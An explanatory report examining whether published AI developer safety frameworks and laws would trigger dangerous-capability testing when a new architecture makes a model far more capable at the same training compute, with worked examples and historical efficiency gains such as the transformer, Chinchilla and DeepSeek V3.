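# AI safety commitments when a new architecture makes models more capable at the same training compute

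## Safety frameworks, thresholds and training compute

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published plan for testing its most capable models for severe risks and protecting those models if they turn out to have dangerous abilities. Most frameworks cover help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined them later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation non-profit METR.

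The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists the EU AI Act among the laws that increasingly require them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

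### The if-then structure

The core of a framework is a conditional promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on these promises, which people in the field call "if-then commitments". Part of their appeal is that people can support them without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. If it arrives soon, the protections are required soon, and if it arrives late or never, developers have to do little more than some testing in the meantime.

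A conditional safety commitment has no effect until someone checks whether its condition is met. A developer must run tests when a trigger occurs, such as a certain increase in training compute, the passage of a certain number of months, or a planned release. Many developers begin with a light test, a quick automated check that helps them decide whether a full evaluation is necessary. In a full evaluation, the developer assesses dangerous capabilities in depth and makes a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

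The capability threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the trigger determines when someone tests a model for it. The two are easy to confuse because a model can "cross" either. A developer with a well-defined capability threshold but a poor trigger can have a dangerous model for months without knowing it.

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since superseded, required staff to make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully evaluated. If it was, they had to map how someone might misuse it, test it without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and try the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. One capability threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds,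 such as an undergraduate science degree. A model at that level needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) by criminals and other non-state groups. If the safeguards were not ready, the company had to find interim measures of equal strength or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete the weights. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap and a series of Risk Reports.

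Version 2.2 required staff to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. A developer's safety margin is the distance below a threshold at which it starts to act this way. The Carnegie Endowment essay gives a reason for having one. Evaluators cannot ethically test whether novices can build a weapon with a model's help, so they use easier stand-ins such as biology questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, so a developer with a safety margin treats it as though it had crossed the threshold.

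Testing matters before release as well as at release, because a developer's own staff and systems may already be using the model (internal deployment), and a thief can steal weights that nobody has deployed. METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the twelve frameworks.

### Why compute became the clock

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a structure called an architecture. Most leading models use the transformer architecture. Training adjusts the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, code and other data. The pretraining loss is its average error on text or code it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2 (in the usual units) corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of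 choosing among seven equally likely next words. Post-training then shapes the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. During training, engineers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which they can test before the run ends.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 such chips a year. The largest training runs have probably passed that size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts.

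Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly and fairly predictably as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, so compute can serve as an indirect proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler point out that all three links are imprecise. Loss can decline gradually while a particular skill appears suddenly, or seems to, depending on how finely the test measures it.

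Compute nonetheless suited testing rules very well. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has commercial reasons to do so, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and cloud providers can verify it without seeing trade secrets. Developers cannot easily evade a compute rule, because with the same methods, less compute produces a weaker model. Capability tests measure risk much better, but a developer cannot run them until the model exists. Lawmakers have also used compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26.

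The weak point is the phrase "with the same methods", as Heim and Koessler were aware. They recommended compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and they expected any loosening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, also treats compute as an initial filter at best, because developers may be able to build high-risk systems with less of it than people had believed. Whether the change is gradual matters a great deal, because a developer can correct for a slow drift by tightening its rule from time to time, but after a sudden break a whole generation of models may pass under the old rule before anyone revises it.

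### Two models of 10^26 FLOP

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. The usual measure of an improvement is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new method's result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it formally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If a new method A′ with compute C/f performs as well as an old method A with compute C, the multiplier is f. Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier, so better methods count as extra compute.

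Suppose a developer trains two models a few months apart, each with 10^26 FLOP. It uses its established method for the first and a new method with a multiplier of 10 for the second.

| | First model | Second model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | none |
| Compute multiplier | 1 | 10 | |
| Effective compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | tenfold |

The second model is as capable as one that would have taken 10^27 FLOP to train under the old method. This is a flat-compute jump, a large capability gain between two models with about the same training compute. If the developer has promised a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in training compute, the second model does not trigger one, because its training compute has not grown. If the promise refers to effective compute instead, the evaluation is due well before the end of the run, after roughly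 40% of training if the multiplier is constant.

A tenfold gain is large but not absurd. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5x a year and cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves by 2x to 6x a year. Together, these rates make effective compute grow 10- to 30-fold in an ordinary year, so the new method delivers between eight months and a year of normal progress at once. In a real case from the same report, OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute.

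A multiplier can also change with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. An efficiency gain is scale-dependent if its multiplier grows with the scale of training. A developer who measures such a gain in a small trial will underestimate its effect in a larger run.

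Effective compute has a practical drawback that raw compute does not. Someone has to measure performance to calculate it, and the answer depends on the measure. Pretraining loss is one candidate. Another is a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simple equation for such a score:

C = k log F + b

In the equation C = k log₁₀(F) + b, C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The slope k is estimated from families of models that share a training recipe, and b captures the part of the score that compute does not explain. A developer can raise C by using more compute, which increases F, or by using a better method, which increases b. When a new architecture makes models more capable at the same training compute, the whole gain appears in b if the slope is unchanged. An architecture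 that improves capability as much as a tenfold increase in compute would therefore raise b by exactly k.

### What "a new architecture" can mean

People use "a new architecture" loosely for almost any leap that does not come from a bigger training run. Strictly, it means a new network design, such as the move from LSTMs to transformers, or the "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. A better training recipe keeps the design but changes how the weights get their values, through the optimisation procedure, the learning-rate schedule, the quality of the data, or the split of compute between a larger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues count both as changes of "algorithm". Both usually lower the pretraining loss at a given compute, which is useful for a testing rule because engineers who follow the loss may notice the gain during the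 run.

Pretraining loss cannot be used to detect gains from post-training, because those gains come after pretraining is finished. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Fine-tuning then typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. In 2024, they still expected pretraining to remain decisive. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

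Developers and customers can use more computation at inference, letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts, without changing the model itself. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rough rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about 0.7 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute might then perform like one trained with 10^27. The benefit is greatest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop improving results after a certain amount of computation.

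In practice these categories overlap. Today's reasoning models are strong because reinforcement learning teaches them to make good use of long inference, and a developer may introduce a new architecture and a new post-training method in the same release. Even "the same training compute" depends on what is counted. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, whereas a recital of the EU AI Act also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If two models have equal pretraining compute but only one then goes through heavy reinforcement learning, their totals may be far apart under the broader definition.

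The source of a gain also affects when a developer can discover it. Engineers can test a new design or recipe on small models before committing to a large run. A post-training method may arrive months after the evaluation of the model it improves, and a better way to use inference may arrive after release. A testing rule therefore needs a condition that would have made the developer test that second 10^26 model, or an early checkpoint of it, before staff relied on it or customers could use it. The condition must not require a full evaluation every time an engineer finds a 5% improvement.

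## What today's frameworks use to decide when to test

Most published developer frameworks would require some test of the second 10^26 FLOP model, which a new method makes as capable as a 10^27 FLOP model trained the old way. But they usually require it when the model is released, or when someone at the company judges that the model is much more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic and OpenAI once tied testing to effective compute, which would have required a test partway through training, but neither company's later texts contain the rule. Few company frameworks use raw training compute as a trigger, and such a trigger would miss the jump in capability entirely. Of the texts discussed here, only Naver's suggests using it, as a stand-in for performance.

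Suppose a developer completes a full evaluation of its first model and begins pretraining the second one 30 days later. Pretraining takes 100 days, the developer uses compute at a steady rate, and the multiplier is 10 throughout. By day 40 of pretraining, the second model has used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to 4 × 10^26 FLOP under the old method. A rule that requires a test after each fourfold growth in effective compute therefore requires one on day 40, and a twofold rule requires tests on days 20, 40 and 80. A three-month interval between tests ends on day 60, and a six-month interval ends on day 150, seven weeks after pretraining has finished. If public release is the only trigger, the test may come even later, after staff have been using the model for some time.

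### Anthropic

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, required the company to evaluate its models after every fourfold jump in effective compute, including jumps during a training run, and every three months to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed if developers had made no improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Staff would estimate it from measured capability, such as the model's loss on a test set.

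A new architecture is an improvement in pretraining technique, so it counts in full under this definition, which requires testing on day 40. Anthropic recognised that checkpoints are awkward to test because an unfinished model has not been through the later stages of fine-tuning, and its performance may not rise in step with compute during the run. It therefore promised to fine-tune mid-training models before evaluating them and planned a sixfold safety margin to cover the gap between tests.

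Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in October 2024, kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the calendar interval to six months, a change that Anthropic (2026) links to a round of evaluations that finished three days late. Version 2.2 (Anthropic, 2025) kept both numbers. Under that version, a model counted as "notably more capable", and so needed a full evaluation, if its results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Otherwise no further testing was required, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could order an evaluation at any time.

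Version 2.2 also defined effective compute more precisely. An increase of K meant that a pretrained model performed as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have done with K times its training compute. In symbols, let P(C) be the performance that the baseline method reaches with compute C, and let p be the new model's measured performance. The developer looks for the compute C* at which P(C*) = p, and divides it by the baseline model's compute C₀:

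K = C* / C₀

For the second model, C* is 10^27 FLOP and C₀ is 10^26, so K is 10, above the trigger of 4. The formula doesn't use the new model's own training compute, so this kind of wording covers a gain from a new architecture.

The definition refers to a pretrained model, so, read literally, it does not count improvements in post-training. If, one month after a full evaluation, researchers had found a reinforcement learning method worth a tenfold increase in compute, the effective-compute condition would not have required a new test, and the calendar condition would not have required one for another five months. An earlier test would have depended on the officer's discretion. Anthropic said it measured such improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them.

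Version 2.2 also used effective compute to limit further training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, defined as one with at least as much effective compute as the first. A new method with a multiplier of 10 would reach that level with a tenth of the raw compute, so the pause would have come much earlier in the run.

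Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no fourfold rule. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which can describe its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. It does not publish a report with each new model, but two events require a separate analysis between reports. The first is when Anthropic publicly deploys a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal deployment could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than earlier models. It must publish that second analysis within 30 days of the determination.

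A tenfold gain would almost certainly count as significant, so the second model would need an analysis at its public release. The requirement is weaker before release, because the 30 days start only when the company makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that. The internal rule also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, so a model that had improved sharply only in biology could be used internally without a separate analysis until the next Risk Report. It might go without one even longer, because the reports cover internal models on the same two grounds. These rules govern what Anthropic must publish, and it can test more often than that, but outsiders can hold it only to the published schedule.

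Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute as part of a capability threshold. Anthropic can cross its threshold for automated AI research if overall AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, and further acceleration seems likely. In the policy's example, effective compute grows 9x in a normal year (3x from more compute and 3x from better efficiency) and about 81x in a year at double speed. A new architecture that added a tenfold jump to a normal year would bring the total to 90x. If AI systems had done much of the work of finding that architecture, the jump could therefore be evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, independent of any test of what the new model can do.

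### OpenAI

Of these texts, only OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, directly mentions new methods in its trigger for testing. OpenAI (2023) promised to run evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

Under the twofold condition, OpenAI would have had to test the second model on days 20, 40 and 80. The breakthrough condition could have applied earlier, since researchers may recognise a breakthrough from small trials before the large run begins. It also does not depend on an estimate of effective compute. However, the passage does not define "major", so OpenAI would have had to decide case by case which of the many small changes that continually improve efficiency qualified. OpenAI evidently regarded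 a doubling as serious, since one of the document's examples of "critical" autonomy is a model that can find and confirm a twofold efficiency improvement by itself.

Version 2 of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has neither condition in its rules on what to test. It covers new and updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless OpenAI has already dealt with the associated risks in a safeguards report. The examples include:

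- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally
- agentic systems, including significant ones for internal use only, that substantially advance the capability frontier
- significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it
- incremental updates or distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

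Every model within this scope goes through automated tests before deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper evaluation. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

In the introduction to version 2 of its framework, OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so releases come more often and the company needs tests that can keep pace. The second 10^26 model would have to undergo those tests before release, regardless of its training compute. During training, however, OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk. A forecast based on training compute would not predict a jump in capability at the same compute.

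Large gains from post-training are treated similarly. Version 2 presumes that a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" capability threshold needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. This exception therefore applies only after somebody notices the increase.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an explanation of how the company's practices fit new laws, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers models that meet the definitions in California's law and the EU AI Act, so its scope, unlike the Preparedness Framework's, depends on legal compute thresholds. Models in scope go through automated evaluations before deployment. OpenAI will update its report on a model covered by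 the EU Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed its capabilities.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules. Between full assessments, the company "may from time to time" run lighter tests. It says it might do so when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed, but it names no fixed point in training for these tests.

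In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework as a result. At the Critical level, version 2 of the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so a test just before release would come too late.

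Later documents put more weight on the period before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, including alignment tests at the internal stage. A requirement tied to reinforcement learning would apply to the second model whatever its training compute, but only after pretraining, when the new architecture would already have produced much of its capability gain.

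### Other developers

METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the triggers of seven more developers. The wording below is from that date. Companies revise these texts often, and Anthropic has since replaced the version quoted there.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework called for a risk assessment at the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the same model needed another one if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The company checked for these changes with capability evaluations, including automated benchmarks, which it might run after pretraining or post-training. The rule contains no compute figure, and the second model would need an assessment simply because it is new. If the developer instead introduced its new method as an update to an existing model, the need for another assessment would depend on what counts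 as "material".

Microsoft had the most definite schedule. It ran a light test, which it called a leading indicator assessment, during and after pretraining and before deployment, and repeated it at least every six months to track improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Any model that showed frontier capabilities then went through a deeper assessment. A jump in capability at the same training compute does not change when these tests happen, and its size should be visible in their results.

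Naver, the South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It added that the amount of computing can serve as an indicator, because performance usually rises with a system's size. But if a new architecture raised performance sixfold at the same training compute, staff using that indicator would miss the increase and wait until the end of the quarter to test, whereas measuring performance directly would prompt an earlier test. A sixfold increase in "performance" is also hard to interpret, since a model that scores 40% on a benchmark cannot score six times as much.

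Meta began by evaluating a first checkpoint and ran further evaluations if the model performed well enough. Amazon evaluated models during training and before deployment, and tested deployed models again before any major update that could meaningfully improve their underlying capabilities. Under both frameworks, a model that became more capable at the same training compute would be tested before release, but the quoted passages do not specify how far into training the first test happens.

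Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, used benchmark scores. Magic would adopt a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations when one of its models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, at the end of a training run. It would also evaluate any model that exceeded the current frontier in coding before deploying it publicly. G42 presumed that a model needed no in-depth testing if it scored lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model known to be clearly below the capability threshold. Both companies' rules respond to a jump in measured ability regardless of training compute. Magic's rules would miss a gain in another area, such as biology, that left coding scores unchanged.

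### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.2, as METR quotes it, signatories assess risk continuously over a model's life, partly by running light tests at "appropriate trigger points". The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute or affordances (roughly, the tools and permissions a model has). If the results warrant it, the signatory broadens or deepens the assessment.

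The list is illustrative, so a signatory has considerable freedom in choosing when to test. It does not include effective compute or benchmark performance. If a signatory schedules light tests by development stage, it might test the second model at the end of pretraining, on day 100. If it schedules them only by raw training compute, at levels above 10^26 FLOP, the second model never reaches a level that triggers a test. The inference-compute option is useful when a developer instead improves a finished model by letting it reason for longer.

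A signatory to the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. After that, Measure 7.6 has signatories update their report on the model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting its risks "has been materially undermined", and at least every six months if the model is among their most capable on the market. New post-training methods or better use of inference could give them such grounds without any change in pretraining compute. OpenAI's governance framework follows Measure 7.6 closely, but its public text only reserves the option to run the light tests that the Code has signatories conduct.

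California's SB 53 bases its reporting deadlines on deployment and the calendar. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These duties would apply to the second model only if it met the law's definition of a frontier model, which depends on training compute.

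### Answers for a tenfold gain at flat compute

The table applies each rule to the second 10^26 FLOP model. Dates refer to the 100-day run described above. The rows from Google DeepMind to G42 use the wording METR quoted in December 2025.

| Framework | What calls for a test or analysis | Would it fire? | Earliest required point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Yes | Day 40 |
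| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold effective compute, six months of post-training gains, or officer's discretion | Yes, for a pretraining gain | Day 40 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report every 3–6 months, or a "significantly more capable" model | Yes, if the company judges the gain significant | Public release, or 30 days after a finding about an internal model |
| OpenAI, beta (2023) | Twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Yes | Day 20, or earlier if staff recognise a breakthrough |
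| OpenAI, version 2 (2025, under revision) | Deployment that might reach a threshold, or an unexpected gain | Yes | Before release, or earlier if forecasts justify it |
| OpenAI, governance framework (2026) | Deployment, a material change in risk, or a six-month review | Yes, if the model is within the legal definitions | Before release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | First external deployment, or a material increase in performance | Yes | External deployment |
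| Microsoft | Set stages of training, deployment, and every six months | Yes | During pretraining |
| Naver | Every quarter, or a sixfold increase in performance | Not early, if compute is the indicator | Day 60 |
| Meta | First checkpoint | Yes | First checkpoint |
| Amazon | During training, before deployment, and before major updates | Yes | During training |
| Magic | 50% on a coding test, or better coding than the current frontier | Only if coding improves enough | End of the run |
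| G42 | Benchmark scores compared with a model known to be below the threshold | Yes, if it scores higher | No fixed point |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points chosen by the signatory, and market release | Yes at release, and earlier if the trigger points are suitable | Depends on the signatory |

### Measuring effective compute in time

The two earliest dates in the table, day 20 and day 40, come from rules based on effective compute. To apply these rules, the developer has to know the second model's effective compute during training, which is harder than it looks from the formula.

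To show that the model is equivalent to 10^27 FLOP of training with the old method, a developer has to know how well that method would have performed at that scale. If its largest run with the old method used 10^26 FLOP, it has to extrapolate the old scaling trend to ten times its last data point. Even the fourfold trigger requires extrapolating by a factor of four. A company that scales up an unchanged method can check the estimate against raw compute, because the two are equal. It needs a check most after changing the architecture, but raw compute no longer provides one.

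Measuring the compute multiplier in small trials and applying it to the large run underestimates effective compute if the gain grows with scale. If the trials show a multiplier of 3 but the true value at full scale is 10, the developer will record the finished model's effective compute as 3 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27, which is too low to meet a fourfold trigger for testing. Anthropic's definitions rule out this method because they are based on measured performance. A framework that uses the phrase "effective compute" without specifying how to measure it allows the method.

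The result also depends on what the developer measures. A new architecture might improve general text prediction as much as tripling compute would, and programming as much as a twelvefold increase would. A developer that used loss on general text, as version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed, would conclude that no test was due. Under version 2.2, Anthropic planned to track a weighted mix of data relevant to the capability thresholds, such as coding and science, which might have detected the larger gain. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and kept the right to replace the metric.

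Under version 2.2, the company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. If training continues during that month, the second model goes from four times the first model's effective compute on day 40 to seven times on day 70. The decision would then concern a checkpoint well behind the current model.

Rules based on judgement avoid these calculations, but they can be circular. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework calls for a test after an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, but a test is the most reliable way to discover such an increase. Anthropic's 30-day limit for internal models likewise begins only when the company has reached a conclusion about the model's risks. Staff may well notice a tenfold gain during ordinary use, particularly in programming, where they use the models every day, but they are much less likely to notice one in virology.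 A developer can avoid this circularity by running light tests on fixed dates or at fixed stages, as Microsoft's framework provided, so that the first measurement does not depend on someone already suspecting a change.

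## How large past efficiency jumps were and how fast they arrived

Since 2017, three changes in method have each made language models far more capable for the same training compute: the transformer, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, and the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced in late 2024. A fourth case, the cheap models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released around the start of 2025, combined many smaller gains. How well a testing rule would have worked in each case depends on the size of the compute multiplier, the time between the first result and a large model that used it, and how much warning small experiments gave.

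### The transformer and the 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to a halving every eight months. They used a statistical analysis of hundreds of published models, so they could estimate the total reduction but could not trace it to particular inventions. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to identify these inventions.

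They started with a modern transformer of just 3.6 million parameters (adjustable weights) and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. After each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of representing word order cut it by 1.44, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer at this small scale, gave a combined saving of 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into units raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

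The separate gains from four changes multiply to a factor of 3.55, but the researchers measured a factor of only 1.33 when they reversed all four at once, probably because the parts of a network work best with others from the same period. A developer that multiplies the results of separate trials will therefore tend to overestimate a new model's effective compute.

Most of the missing factor depends on scale, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues extended the loss trends for both designs to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their trend-line figure for a leading training run in 2023, and got a multiplier of 352. The Chinchilla correction of 2022 contributes a further factor of 3.7, and innovations with the same benefit at every scale contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. The paper's abstract gives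 6,930, which comes from an earlier version of the calculation. The revised total leaves a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, other innovations or errors in the measured slopes.

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the explained gain, and the transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88%. Most of the gain came from one invention that became more valuable as companies spent more on compute, though it had looked like the result of a steady stream of inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If the whole field had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of its training runs, the usual statistical method would still have shown algorithms improving every year.

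Measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary transformers, because they assume that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. A developer that measures effective compute against a very old method will therefore learn little from the growth it records about how its latest model differs from the previous one.

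The figure of 352 also rests on extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers extended the trend by five orders of magnitude to reach 10^22 FLOP. They assumed that both slopes stay constant and that LSTMs would not have improved much with the years of tuning that transformers have received. When they varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from a research group that tracks AI trends, calls the extrapolation heroic. The experiments do show the transformer's advantage growing within the range they covered, but its size at 10^22 FLOP is very uncertain.

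There was plenty of warning before the transformer was used in very large models. Google researchers published it in 2017, anyone could try it, and very large models followed two to three years later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 in 2019 and about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020. A small trial would have shown a nearly eightfold gain, enough to prompt a closer look, though about 45 times smaller than the extrapolated gain at 10^22 FLOP.

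### The Chinchilla correction

The second large gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data, with no new component. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this division. For every tenfold increase in compute, it prescribed a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

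Chinchilla is the clearest case on record of a jump in capability without more training compute. DeepMind trained it with the same compute as Gopher and essentially the same architecture, and published the two models less than four months apart. Epoch AI's index gives Gopher 104 points and Chinchilla 111, a gap of about ten months of progress at the pace of the time. The scores' uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap heavily.

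The gain from switching from the old rule for model size to the new one grows with the compute budget. A formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from DeepMind's results puts it at about 1.2× for a budget of 10^20 FLOP, 1.8× at 10^21, 3.4× at 10^22 and 7× at 10^23. The gain for Gopher was smaller because Gopher was already smaller than the old rule recommended. By DeepMind's fitted law, a model with a better balance of size and training data could have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. The actual jump was therefore about fourfold, the level at which Anthropic's former rule would have required a test.

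Byrnes suggests two reasons why nobody corrected the mistake for two years. It did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it required an expensive series of large runs with different balances of model size and data. Small trials would have shown almost nothing. Outsiders had no warning, because DeepMind published the discovery and the large model in the same paper. A testing rule that applied only to new architectures would also not have covered the change, because the architecture stayed the same.

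### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model, on December 26, 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates the total at 3.4 × 10^24. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final run cost roughly $5.5 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

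People have disagreed ever since about whether V3 was ahead of the trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2025 essay that it was an expected point on a falling cost curve. The answer depends on which older model V3 is compared with. METR's time horizon measures capability as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. V3's time horizon was 18 minutes, against about 5 minutes for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. By the estimates Epoch AI collected, V3 used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4. Over 21 months, that is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, which is a minimum because V3 was also clearly the better model.

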